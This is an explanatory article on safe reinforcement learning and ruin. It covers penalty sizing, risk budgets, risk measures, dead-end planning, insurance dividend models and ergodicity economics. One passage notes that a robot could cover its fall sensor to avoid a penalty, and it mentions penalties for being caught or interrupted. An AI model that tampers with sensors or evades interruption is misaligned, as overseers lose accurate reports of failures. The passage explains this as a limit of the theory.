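The paper's chain-walk example shows why a small penalty can fail. An agent moves along a short chain of states and loses points for each step until the run ends. Entering the unsafe state also ends the run, so if the penalty is small, the agent enters it to stop losing points. For example, if the agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is 10 steps away and the unsafe state is 1 step away, the agent scores higher by going to the goal only if the penalty exceeds 9 points.

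When outcomes are uncertain, the penalty also has to reflect how much control the agent has. *ROSARL* uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest average time to an ending under any policy that is sure to reach one. The controllability C (unrelated to the charge C above) is the smallest nonzero difference that a choice of policy can make to the probability of a safe ending. A penalty is large enough if it exceeds

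(r_max − r_min) × D / C

By accepting more risk, an agent can gain at most the reward range times the diameter from other rewards. The formula divides this by C because a policy that reduces the risk by 1 percentage point avoids only 1% of the penalty on average. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 20 steps and a controllability of 0.01, the formula gives 2,000. The calculation for the delivery robot had the same form, dividing a gain of about 49 points by a 1% risk.

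An early version of the work presented this formula as exact. The 2024 revision treats it as a bound and shows that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

The latest version, from *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), replaces the calculation with a simple rule. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty. The rule works with any standard learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. In the paper's experiments, agents learned safe policies for complex simulated control tasks.

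But the rule doesn't separately account for how much the agent's choices change the risk, so it may set too small a penalty when they change it only slightly. The delivery robot is such a case, although the original theory doesn't cover its endless runs. At γ = 0.99, accurate estimates of its state values would all lie between 0 and about 950, so the rule would set a penalty below 1,000, but the robot needs one above 4,312.

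### What oversized penalties cost

The theorems put no upper limit on the penalty, but the need to learn a policy does. *ROSARL* tests different penalties in the chain-walk and finds that small ones leave the learned policy unsafe and large ones slow learning.

Massiani and colleagues say that very large penalties are likely to cause poor exploration and numerical problems. An agent that meets a huge penalty early in training may stop trying similar actions, including ones it needs for the task. The numerical problems arise because a neural network has to represent values of very different sizes at once. A 1% error in an estimate of −100,000 is 1,000 points, ten times what the delivery robot earns for a parcel. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

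In experiments with an earlier version of the learned Minmax penalty, the right size depended on how often the agent slipped. The agent had to reach a goal in a gridworld without stepping into lava, and with some probability it slipped, making a random move instead of the one it chose. When it never slipped, a relatively small penalty kept it safe. As the slip probability rose to 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer routes away from the lava. It still fell in more often, because it started right beside the lava and could not avoid sometimes slipping in.

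The researchers also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and made collisions end the run. They compared the penalty with a standard learning algorithm and two constrained methods set to allow no safety violations. All three earned high returns over short runs that often ended in a collision. Adding the learned penalty to the standard algorithm greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns.

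An effective penalty can also make it harder for the agent to learn which states are safe. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that a safer policy produces fewer violations during training. The agent then has less data about the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so its estimate of that boundary gets worse, which can eventually make the policy less safe.

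### Ten times the penalty for a broken bearing

A maintenance experiment shows that a larger penalty can achieve little. Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, simulated six machine bearings that wear out after 515 to 2,803 steps. One crew could service one bearing per step. Each service deducted 25 points, and each working bearing deducted 1 point per step. The researchers varied the penalty for a failure from 100 to 10,000 points. In separate runs, they trained agents with the failure penalty multiplied by 10 and evaluated them with the original penalty.

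An agent trained with DQN did almost no maintenance and let all six bearings fail at every failure cost up to 5,000, with or without the multiplier. At a failure cost of 10,000, an average of 5.7 bearings failed without the multiplier. With the multiplier, which raised the training penalty to 100,000, an average of 4.7 failed, but all six failed when the lifetime after each service was random. PPO, another standard algorithm, did more maintenance, but the multiplier had no consistent effect on it either. At a failure cost of 10,000, it averaged 1.2 failures without the multiplier and 1.5 with it. A planning program that treated failure as forbidden had no failures at any failure cost.

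Lee and colleagues consider discounting a plausible explanation for the DQN result, because at γ = 0.99 an agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead and most failures are much further away. They also list other possible causes, including exploration and errors in the network's estimates.

Discounting cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalty is barely discounted when a bearing is one step from failure. Servicing the bearing loses 25 points, and running it afterwards loses about 100 discounted points. At γ = 0.99, the best policy would therefore service each bearing just before it failed if the failure penalty were more than about 125 points. DQN did not find this policy even with a training penalty of 100,000.

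Random exploration may have given the DQN agent few chances to learn the penalty for a failure. At least 5% of its actions during training were random, and six of the seven possible actions sent the crew to a bearing. At that rate, the crew would service each bearing by accident about once every 140 steps. Most bearings would then rarely have become old enough to fail.

The cost formula also penalized failure surprisingly little, because a broken bearing adds no running costs. If the crew never services the six bearings and all of them fail, the total is 7,534 points plus the six failure costs, compared with 49,176 points for the planner's schedule. Without discounting, doing no maintenance therefore gives a lower total until each failure adds more than about 6,940 points. As with the shelf robot, staying safe loses points at every step, so a more far-sighted agent needs a larger penalty.

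The same comparison helps explain why the multiplier had so little effect. For each agent, the researchers kept the saved version with the lowest total cost in evaluation, where the multiplier did not apply. At failure costs up to 5,000, this rule favored versions that did no maintenance over any that serviced the bearings as the planner did. The results at 10,000 are stronger evidence of a failure to learn, because maintenance had the lower total cost at that level.

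### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees need a safe option to exist, or at least a safer one for *ROSARL*. If a designer can identify the unsafe actions in advance, the size of the penalty no longer matters. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) studies a filter that replaces any action that might take the agent out of the largest safe set and leaves the rest unchanged. It proves that an agent trained and used with this filter can get as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails, even when outcomes are random. The delivery robot would then take the safe route at any discount factor. The proof assumes that the safe set is not empty, that the agent starts inside it and that a perfect filter is available.

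The penalty also has to apply to every failure that matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, an engineer specifies which states are violations, and the algorithm works out only which other states lead to them. A penalty for falling over gives a walking robot no incentive to protect an arm that it could break without falling.

The set of failures must also stay fixed. If a robot can cover the sensor that reports a fall, it can avoid the penalty without avoiding the fall, and a larger penalty gives it a stronger reason to do so. The theorems do not cover this case because they apply the penalty to the failure itself. (Penalties for being caught or interrupted raise a related problem.)

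Finally, the theorems describe exactly optimal policies. Many learning algorithms instead use entropy regularization, a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions, which leaves every action some probability of being chosen. In a common version with a bonus weight of 10, an unsafe action worth 50 points less than a safe one would still be about 0.7% as likely. A larger penalty makes unsafe actions rarer but never rules them out. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) found that this randomness can make the learned policies more robust to disturbances.

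Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. The proof by Massiani and colleagues requires the value of safe states not to depend on the penalty, but a network estimates the values of safe and doomed states with the same parameters, so changing the penalty can alter both estimates. The researchers leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

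## How do ruin constraints and risk-sensitive objectives differ from a penalty?

A penalty lowers the agent's reward if ruin occurs, so the agent accepts some chance of ruin whenever the expected reward outweighs the expected penalty. A ruin constraint limits that chance regardless of the reward available. A risk-sensitive objective gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. The choice among the three matters mainly when every useful policy carries some risk of ruin, because if the agent can avoid ruin completely, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a ban.

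### A cap on ruin needs a horizon

An agent that runs a risk q of ruin at every step survives n steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Risk per step | Survival over 100 steps | Survival over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If every step carries the same probability of ruin q above zero, the probability of surviving n steps falls towards 0 as n grows, so eventual ruin is certain. A rule such as "never take an action with more than a 0.1% chance of ruin" therefore puts no limit on the agent's lifetime risk. To limit that risk, the designer has to cap the total probability of ruin over a stated number of steps, or make the risk per step shrink.

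The risk of ruin at each step also has to shrink fast enough. If it starts at 1% and halves at every step, the lifetime risk stays below 2%. If it falls more slowly, to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on, eventual ruin is still certain, although about 87% of agents would survive the first million steps.

### Spending a risk budget

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a budget η for the separate cost:

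maximise E[sum of rewards], subject to E[sum of costs] ≤ η

E is the average over runs. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of ruin.

Suppose the delivery robot, with γ = 0.99, may have at most a 5% lifetime chance of being destroyed in the crowd. Its best policy is to take the direct route on its first five trips, which lowers its chance of survival to 95.1%. It can use the remaining allowed risk by taking the direct route on the sixth trip with about 10% probability. After that it takes the safe route forever. This policy is worth about 617 points, compared with 439 for always taking the safe route and 851 for always taking the direct one.

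No fixed penalty for destruction produces this behavior. If the penalty is below about 4,312 points, the robot's best policy is to go through the crowd on every trip, and if it is above that, the best policy is never to do so. The constrained policy has to count trips and choose at random on the sixth. It also depends on having one risk budget for the robot's whole life. If the robot recalculated its plan after five trips with a new 5% budget, it would make five more trips through the crowd, and if it kept doing this, someone would eventually destroy it.

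Massiani and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two states. In the safe state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move to the failure state for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk may not exceed 0.01. They treat this as a single choice of θ, the probability of moving to the failure state. Reward and risk arrive one step later, so their discounted values are both 0.1θ. The best policy within the risk limit therefore fails with a probability of 10%.

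If a penalty p replaces the budget, the policy's value becomes 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). The best policy is to fail for certain if p is below 10 and never to fail if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy has value 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of failure to a 100% chance.

Strong duality guarantees that the right policy is among the best at some critical penalty, but other policies that score equally well may exceed the budget. Many learning algorithms for constrained problems adjust the penalty as they go, and Massiani and colleagues note that these algorithms typically rely on the assumption that the policy they find stays within the budget. A budget of exactly zero avoids this difficulty because it only forbids the agent to leave the viability kernel, and within the kernel the agent faces an ordinary unconstrained problem.

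### The worst 5% and the exponential

A cap on the probability of ruin does not account for when ruin happens or how severe it is, as *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* (2022) points out. Risk measures, which mostly come from finance and insurance, reduce a distribution of outcomes to one number and can account for severity. Two risk measures are common in reinforcement learning.

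Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. An agent with this objective chooses the policy for which this average is best and ignores how good the other outcomes are.

The entropic measure, or exponential objective, uses all outcomes but inflates the bad ones:

ERM(X) = −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)]

X is the return and λ is the strength of the agent's risk aversion. According to *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), the measure approaches the average return as λ falls to 0 and the worst possible return as λ grows without limit.

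An agent can accept a gamble with a 99% chance of winning 10 points and a 1% chance of ruin, which loses L points. Declining is worth 0. The table calculates CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes and uses λ = 0.01 for the entropic measure.

| Loss at ruin (L) | Average | CVaR | Entropic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | −12 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | −0.1 | −192 | −540 |
| 10,000 | −90 | −1,992 | −9,539 |

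The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% that end in ruin and another 4% that win 10 points. CVaR therefore gives ruin a weight of 20%, so each extra point of loss lowers CVaR by 0.2 points, while the average falls by only 0.01. The entropic measure barely changes with small losses, but for large ones it falls by almost a full point for each point of loss. It is then about −L + 460, where the 460 is the only adjustment for ruin being unlikely. An agent that maximises the average stops accepting the gamble when the loss reaches 990, compared with 234 under the entropic measure and 40 under CVaR.

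Once the probability of ruin reaches 5%, the worst 5% of outcomes are all ruin, and CVaR is −L. It is still −L if the probability rises to 50%, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller risk.

The entropic measure depends on the units of reward. If a designer switches from measuring reward in points to tenths of a point and leaves λ unchanged, the agent becomes ten times as risk-averse. Doubling every reward doubles CVaR and doesn't change the agent's choices. This proportional scaling is one of the conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) classifies CVaR as coherent and the entropic measure as not. A variant called entropic value at risk is coherent because λ is chosen separately for each distribution, with a correction term.

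### Caution that fades

Although the entropic measure depends on units, it is popular in sequential problems because it is easier to plan with. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes it as the only risk measure that lets a planner work backwards through a run one step at a time. With CVaR, by contrast, the best next action can depend on how much the agent has already won or lost.

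Discounting removes part of this advantage. It multiplies the amounts in a gamble t steps ahead by γᵗ, and an agent with an exponential objective is nearly risk-neutral about small gambles. Its effective risk aversion therefore falls from λ now to γλ at the next step and γᵗλ after t steps. As a result, its best policy can change over time even if the environment does not.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026), Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues study Evan Porteus's 1975 version of the objective, which keeps risk aversion fixed at every step. In their example, the agent loses 10 points per step in a bad state it can never leave, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 that state is worth −100. In the other state, the agent can wait and earn nothing, or earn 1 point at a 1% risk of falling into the bad state.

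An agent that maximises its average return takes the risk at every step, because taking it immediately is worth 0.917 and waiting one step first is worth 0.826. The agent is then certain to end up in the bad state. Under the Porteus version, taking the risk is worth −47.6 and waiting is worth 0, so the agent never takes it.

The agent in the same example behaves differently if the exponential objective applies to the discounted return as a whole. With the same initial risk aversion (λ is about 0.11), it refuses the gamble for 38 steps. By then its effective λ has fallen to about 0.002, and it takes the gamble at every step after that. It also ends up in the bad state for certain, but later. Thoppe and colleagues prove that the best values under the two versions converge as γ approaches 1, but only for finite problems with nonnegative rewards in which every run is certain to end.

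Another remedy is to drop discounting. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2025) show that undiscounted total reward has an optimal policy that does not change over time, under either the entropic risk measure or entropic value at risk. Rewards may be positive or negative, and the main condition is that the process is transient, meaning roughly that every run eventually ends. They suggest that total reward may be the better criterion for many risk-averse problems.

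Their methods needed the exact transition probabilities. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns the same policies from experience, and it converged quickly and reliably on small problems. The theory would not cover the delivery robot, because a robot on the safe route never stops.

Strong risk aversion can also make an undiscounted objective diverge. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and each step has a 1% chance of ending the run. The average loss is only 100 points, but for any λ above about 0.01, the entropic measure is minus infinity, because exp(λ × loss) grows faster than the probability of a long run shrinks. If all of the agent's options were like this, they would all have a value of minus infinity, and the objective could not rank them.

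### Infinite penalties and lexical rules

The same thing happens if a designer decides that ruin is too bad to have a price and sets the penalty to infinity. If a perfectly safe policy exists, the agent chooses it. If every option carries some chance of ruin, every option has an expected value of minus infinity, and a risk of one in a million ties with a risk of 99%. (Maximising the growth rate of wealth has the same effect among gambles that could each leave the agent with nothing.)

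*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives two ways around this for planning problems. In the standard problem, each action has a cost, and the agent looks for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest average cost. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The standard theory assumes that there are no dead ends, so it doesn't cover a rover on Mars or a robot in a building with stairs.

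Kolobov and colleagues give the example of an ascent of Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death and the climbers assign an infinite penalty to death. Every route then has the same infinite expected penalty, so they replace the penalty with a lexical rule, which compares policies on one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. The agent first maximises the probability of reaching the goal. Among the policies that tie, it chooses the one with the lowest average cost over the runs that succeed.

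This criterion ranks every policy, but any difference in the probability of success, however small, outweighs any difference in cost. A route with a 90.0001% chance of success beats one with a 90% chance even if it costs a million times as much.

It also matters whether an agent's first priority is to maximise its chance of reaching the goal or to minimise its chance of ruin. Kolobov and colleagues treat maximising the chance of reaching a summit and minimising the chance of a deadly accident as the same thing, which holds only if climbing is compulsory. If it is optional, a climber who puts survival first will stay at home. In their model, an agent that never reaches the goal has failed, even if it is unharmed.

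A lexical rule still needs a horizon. If one policy has a 1% risk of ruin at every step and another has a 0.1% risk, both are certain to end in ruin eventually. A rule that puts the probability of eventual ruin first therefore ranks them as equal and chooses between them by reward.

### A finite price for a dead end

The second solution, a finite penalty D, suits failures that can be priced, such as missing a concert in another city. A private jet would almost guarantee arriving on time, but missing the concert costs only the ticket, so a sensible traveler takes an ordinary flight and risks missing a connection.

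A penalty of D for entering a dead end can make a state worse than a dead end even though the agent can still reach the goal from it. Suppose D is 100, and a state has only one action, which costs 1.01 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal and a 99% chance of leading to a dead end. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end. Raising D doesn't help if the cost of the action rises with it, as it does in the general form of the example.

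Kolobov and colleagues let the agent give up at any point by incurring a penalty of D. The expected cost from any state then can't exceed D, and the problem becomes an ordinary planning problem with one extra action. The agent quits as soon as its expected cost of carrying on reaches D.

They prove that above some finite threshold for D, the best policies are exactly those of the lexical rule. At or below the threshold, an agent can choose a policy with a much lower chance of success. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. At D = 4 both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second. If the lower-cost action failed only 0.1% of the time, D would have to exceed 2,000 before the agent preferred the action that always works. As with the *ROSARL* bound, the threshold grows as the difference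 in risk shrinks.

They know of no principled way to choose the penalty D but found a suitable value easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems, most with unavoidable dead ends, D = 500 gave the same best policies as the lexical rule, and solving the finite version was at least ten times faster. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) later refined the definition of a dead end by distinguishing between states from which no policy can reach the goal and states from which a particular policy cannot reach it but another can.

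### The insurer that always goes bankrupt

Insurance mathematicians studied these questions decades before reinforcement learning. They had mainly calculated the probability that an insurer's claims would exhaust its reserves. *The optimal dividend barrier in the Gamma-Omega model*, by Albrecher, Gerber and Shiu, describes how the mathematician Bruno de Finetti departed from this approach in 1957. In the older models, a company that escaped ruin accumulated money without limit, but real companies pay dividends. De Finetti proposed maximising the expected discounted dividends paid until ruin, and under the best strategy for doing so, ruin is typically certain.

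In the simpler models, the company's best strategy is to pay out all reserves above a certain level, called a barrier, and nothing below it. Its reserves can then never exceed the barrier, so the chance that the next year's losses wipe them out never falls below some fixed positive number, which makes ruin certain over an unlimited future.

For example, suppose a company earns 1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million, and discounts at 5% a year. Under the classical formula, its barrier is about 8.4 million. If it started there and never paid a dividend, its reserves would tend to grow, so its risk would shrink each year and its lifetime probability of ruin would be only 1.5%. If it instead paid out everything above the barrier, it would be certain to be ruined, after about 120 years on average.

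Shareholders who discount at 5% value a payment 120 years away at about 0.2% of its face amount, so they lose little if it is never made. Albrecher and colleagues show that discounting is mathematically equivalent to a constant risk of closure, so the company behaves exactly like one that doesn't discount but faces closure by an outside event at a rate of 5% a year.

Their model also separates ruin, when reserves fall below zero, from bankruptcy, when the company closes. A company can keep trading with negative reserves, at a risk of bankruptcy that depends on the size of the deficit. This lowers the best barrier, so a company that expects to survive insolvency keeps less in reserve. *Outrunning the Omega Clock* (2026) likewise combines ruin with a second kind of default, caused by spending too long in distress.

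Later models added a charge at ruin. In the model of *Optimal dividends problem with a terminal value for spectrally positive Levy processes* (2013), a barrier remains the best strategy when the company pays a penalty at ruin. A charge can therefore postpone ruin but not prevent it. For the company in the example, starting at its barrier:

| Charge at ruin | Best barrier | Average time to ruin |
|---|---|---|
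| None | 8.4 million | 120 years |
| 100 million | 12.2 million | 880 years |
| 1 billion | 16.3 million | 6,700 years |

This differs from the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, in which a finite penalty eliminates ruin altogether, because their agent has a perfectly safe option and the insurer does not. A long enough run of losses can ruin even a company that never pays a dividend.

In some models, the charge depends on the size of the failure. Gerber, Shiu and Smith (2006), in *Maximizing Dividends without Bankruptcy*, subtract the deficit at ruin from the dividends, following an argument that shareholders should cover it. Avram, Palmowski and Pistorius (2011), in *On Gerber-Shiu functions and optimal dividend distribution for a Lévy risk process*, solve a general version in which the payment at ruin depends on the shortfall. Owners can also prevent ruin by injecting new capital. *Optimal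 dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (2025) charges them more than 1 for each unit they inject, because otherwise the model would reward excessive injections.

Other researchers cap the probability of ruin. Ruin is eventually certain under any barrier strategy, so *Optimization of dividend and reinsurance strategies under ruin probability constraint* (2010) applies its cap over a fixed period. If the usual barrier doesn't satisfy the cap, the company has to raise the barrier until it does.

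A company can meet a cap on its lifetime risk of ruin if it lets its reserves grow. Strini and Thonhauser (2021), in *Time-inconsistent view on a dividend problem with penalty*, calculate the smallest starting reserve that makes this possible. With a cap of 1%, the company in the example needs 9.2 million, and if it starts with only that much, it can pay no dividends at first. If it starts with 20 million, it could pay out half its average earnings every year and have a lifetime risk of about 0.7%.

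Strini and Thonhauser turn their cap on ruin into a penalty and then look for the penalty at which the company just meets the cap. They discount dividends and ruin at different rates. When the rate for ruin is zero, the cap applies to the plain probability of ruin. Because the rates differ, the balance between dividends and ruin shifts over the years, and the plan that looked best at the start no longer looks best to the managers who have to carry it out. They therefore look for an equilibrium, a dividend strategy that later managers would not gain by briefly abandoning.

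## Does ergodicity economics give a separate reason to avoid ruin?

Penalties, constraints and risk measures all change how much ruin counts in an average over possible runs. Supporters of ergodicity economics, a research program led by the physicist Ole Peters, reject that average. They argue that an individual lives through only one run, so an agent should maximise growth along that run. This argument gives a separate reason to avoid ruin when an agent's gains are proportional to what it already has. The reason is much weaker for the delivery robot, because its points per trip never grow.

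### A favorable bet that loses money

The program's standard example is a repeated coin toss. A player starts with $100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. The average multiplier per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% per round.

After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over many rounds, about half the tosses are heads, so a typical player loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5.1% per round (√0.9 is about 0.949).

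After 100 rounds, average wealth is $13,150 and median wealth is 52 cents. About 14% of players are ahead at that point, but only about 1 in 7,000 are ahead after 1,000 rounds. A few very lucky players keep the average high. More than half of the 100-round average comes from the roughly one player in 60,000 who gets at least 71 heads.

Tails always leaves a player with 60% of their stake, so no player ever reaches zero. The coin toss therefore has no absorbing state, and players go broke only in the sense that their wealth shrinks towards zero.

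### How much to stake

A player can do better by staking a fixed fraction F of current wealth on each toss. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F. One of each multiplies it by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

The slope of this expression is 0.1 − 0.4F, which is zero at F = 0.25. At that stake, two rounds multiply wealth by 1.0125, or about 0.6% growth per round.

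| Stake | Typical growth per round | Average after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.6% | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | 0% | $1,181 | $100 |
| 75% | −1.9% | $3,970 | $15 |
| 100% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 |

Raising the stake always raises the average, but beyond a quarter of wealth it lowers the median. The Kelly criterion, a gambling rule named after John Kelly, who published it in a 1956 paper, is to choose the stake with the fastest long-run growth. This is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of wealth, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition.

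An agent that follows this rule never stakes all its wealth on a bet that could lose the whole stake. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of losing everything outweighs any finite prize. But the agent does stake all its wealth if the possible loss is small enough, as it would be if tails took only 10% of the stake instead of 40%.

### The ergodicity transformation

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that an average over many players matters only when the players share their money or when the quantity being averaged is ergodic, meaning that its average over time in one run equals its average over many runs. Wealth in the coin toss is not ergodic. But each toss changes the logarithm of wealth by +0.405 or −0.511, however rich the player is, so the average change of −0.053 is the same across many players in one round and for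 one player over many rounds.

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, use the term ergodicity transformation for a function that converts wealth into a quantity whose changes are independent and have the same distribution at every step. If an agent gains and loses fixed amounts, wealth itself has this property, and the agent should maximise average money. If gains and losses are proportional to wealth, the transformation is the logarithm. Some processes have no such transformation, such as wealth that grows in proportion to its size but has random swings of constant size.

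In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a utility function describes how much a person values each amount of money, and can differ between people. Peters and Adamou instead derive the function from how wealth grows. They write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", because a person with linear utility stakes everything in the coin toss and almost surely ends up with next to nothing.

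Peters and Gell-Mann also use the argument to explain caution about bankruptcy. Someone whose wealth grows by multiplication can't recover from zero, so zero is an absorbing state. Suppose a person with $100 considers a lottery that pays at least $1. As the ticket price approaches $101, the average change in the logarithm of wealth falls without limit, however large the top prize is, as long as it is finite. The person doesn't need a separate penalty for bankruptcy. (They do not apply the method to one-off gambles, such as a coin toss just before the player dies.)

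### The economists' objections

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) respond to Peters's 2019 accusation that economists make "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". They reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions, including for decisions a person makes only once. The average outcome can be a sensible way to rank distributions even if nobody receives it, just as people planning for tomorrow consider outcomes that never happen.

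They also give an example in which the option with the higher growth rate is clearly worse. A person with $10,000 chooses between two options, each lasting three rounds. Option A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Option B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10^−200,000. B yields $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. But A has the higher average growth rate, because its average growth per round, in powers of ten, is −3, compared with about −19 for B.

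Peters and Adamou's criterion does not cover this case, because they compare options only after enough time has passed for luck to stop mattering. Most people who kept choosing B would not meet the disaster until about round 7,000. The example still shows that the criterion can be useless over a short horizon. The same objection applies to an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility, who would also choose A, because the logarithm differs greatly even between amounts of money that are all too small to buy anything.

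Doctor and colleagues add that people spend money as they go and care about more than their final wealth. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, tests ergodicity economics on this point with an investor who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income, and decides how much to spend and how much to put into shares. Standard economic theory gives an answer once the investor's utility function is known. Toda finds no answer in ergodicity economics and concludes that it makes too few testable predictions to count as a science.

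Where both theories apply, they can recommend very different portfolios. If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%, the growth-optimal investor puts everything into shares. An investor with a commonly used utility function and a risk aversion of 4 puts in a quarter. The two theories recommend the same portfolio only when risk aversion is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. It is reasonable to give up some growth for smaller fluctuations. In the coin toss, for example, a player who stakes 12.5% instead of 25% keeps about three quarters of the growth with half the fluctuation.

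Peters and Adamou respond to the charge that the theory is untestable by saying it predicts that a person's apparent attitude to risk should change if the way their wealth grows changes. They cite an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which volunteers chose between gambles that added or subtracted fixed amounts in one session, and between gambles that multiplied their money in another. The volunteers were more cautious with the multiplicative gambles, as the theory predicts.

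Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the experiment, offer another explanation. Only 10 of the 312 choices in each session counted towards the payment, and multiplicative gambles are harder to work out. Volunteers who dislike unknown probabilities would therefore be more cautious with these gambles anyway. The prediction is testable, but this experiment doesn't settle whether growth explains the result.

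Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that ergodicity economics is traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, say this misreads the theory, but accept that the criticism would be justified if the theory applied only where no measurable uncertainty remained. They also cite Peters and Adamou's mapping between ergodicity economics and expected utility theory, which shows that the two give the same choices when a person's utility function is the ergodicity transformation. Toda (2024), in the revised *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, replies that this still does not solve the investor's three-period problem.

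### Learning agents in the coin toss

The dispute over human preferences matters less for artificial agents, because a designer chooses their objective. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a standard algorithm, PPO, learns to bet in a way that leads to ruin. They trained it for 100,000 episodes to choose what fraction of its wealth to stake, first with the change in wealth as the reward, then again with the change in the logarithm of wealth. Each trained agent played 100 games of 1,000 rounds, starting with 100 points.

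| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first agent lost money in a typical game. Its mean over 100 games was also the lowest, although it had trained to maximise the mean, because 100 games almost never include the rare enormous wins. When the researchers ran its policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000. None of the agents matched a player who always stakes a quarter of their money, whose median would be about 49,800.

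The third agent's method derives the function from a record of how wealth changes in one game, so the logarithm need not be specified in advance. It estimates how the typical size of a change depends on current wealth, then builds a function that rises more slowly where changes are larger. In the coin toss, changes are proportional to wealth, so the function should rise in proportion to 1/wealth, which makes it the logarithm. An exponential transformation, common in risk-sensitive learning, did worse here. With its risk-averse form, the agent always learned to stake nothing.

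The researchers also tested the learned transformation on two simulated control tasks, changing the equipment after training. The transformation helped slightly when a cart had to balance a longer pole. When a robot arm's link was lengthened, the standard algorithm scored close to the minimum, while the transformed version still reached its target. These gains suggest greater robustness, but they do not show that the agent had learned to weigh irreversible failure correctly.

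Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, add an estimate of long-run growth to the usual average reward, with a weight λ between 0 and 1, instead of learning a transformation. The estimate is a modified geometric mean. The algorithm adds up the last N rewards, takes the N-th root of the total's absolute value, and restores the sign. On a simulated lunar lander, every positive λ they tested gave better results than ordinary multi-step learning, and on the pole-balancing task most did.

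Because this estimate takes a root, each extra point of penalty counts for less, whereas a logarithm makes losses count for more as wealth approaches zero. With N = 2, for example, the estimate turns a total of −100 into −10 and −10,000 into −100. The theory also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out absorbing states.

The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues describes a third approach, in which an agent faces the same multiplicative choice many times within one training episode. Suppose a risky option multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and a safe option leaves it unchanged. An agent that maximises average wealth switches to the safe option when the chance of the bad outcome exceeds 56%, while one that maximises growth switches at 44%. In the tutorial's experiments, repetition moved agents from the average-maximising threshold towards the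 growth-maximising one. The risky option still gives the higher exact average up to 56%, however many rounds there are. Repetition seems to work because long runs of wins become too rare for the agent to encounter in training.

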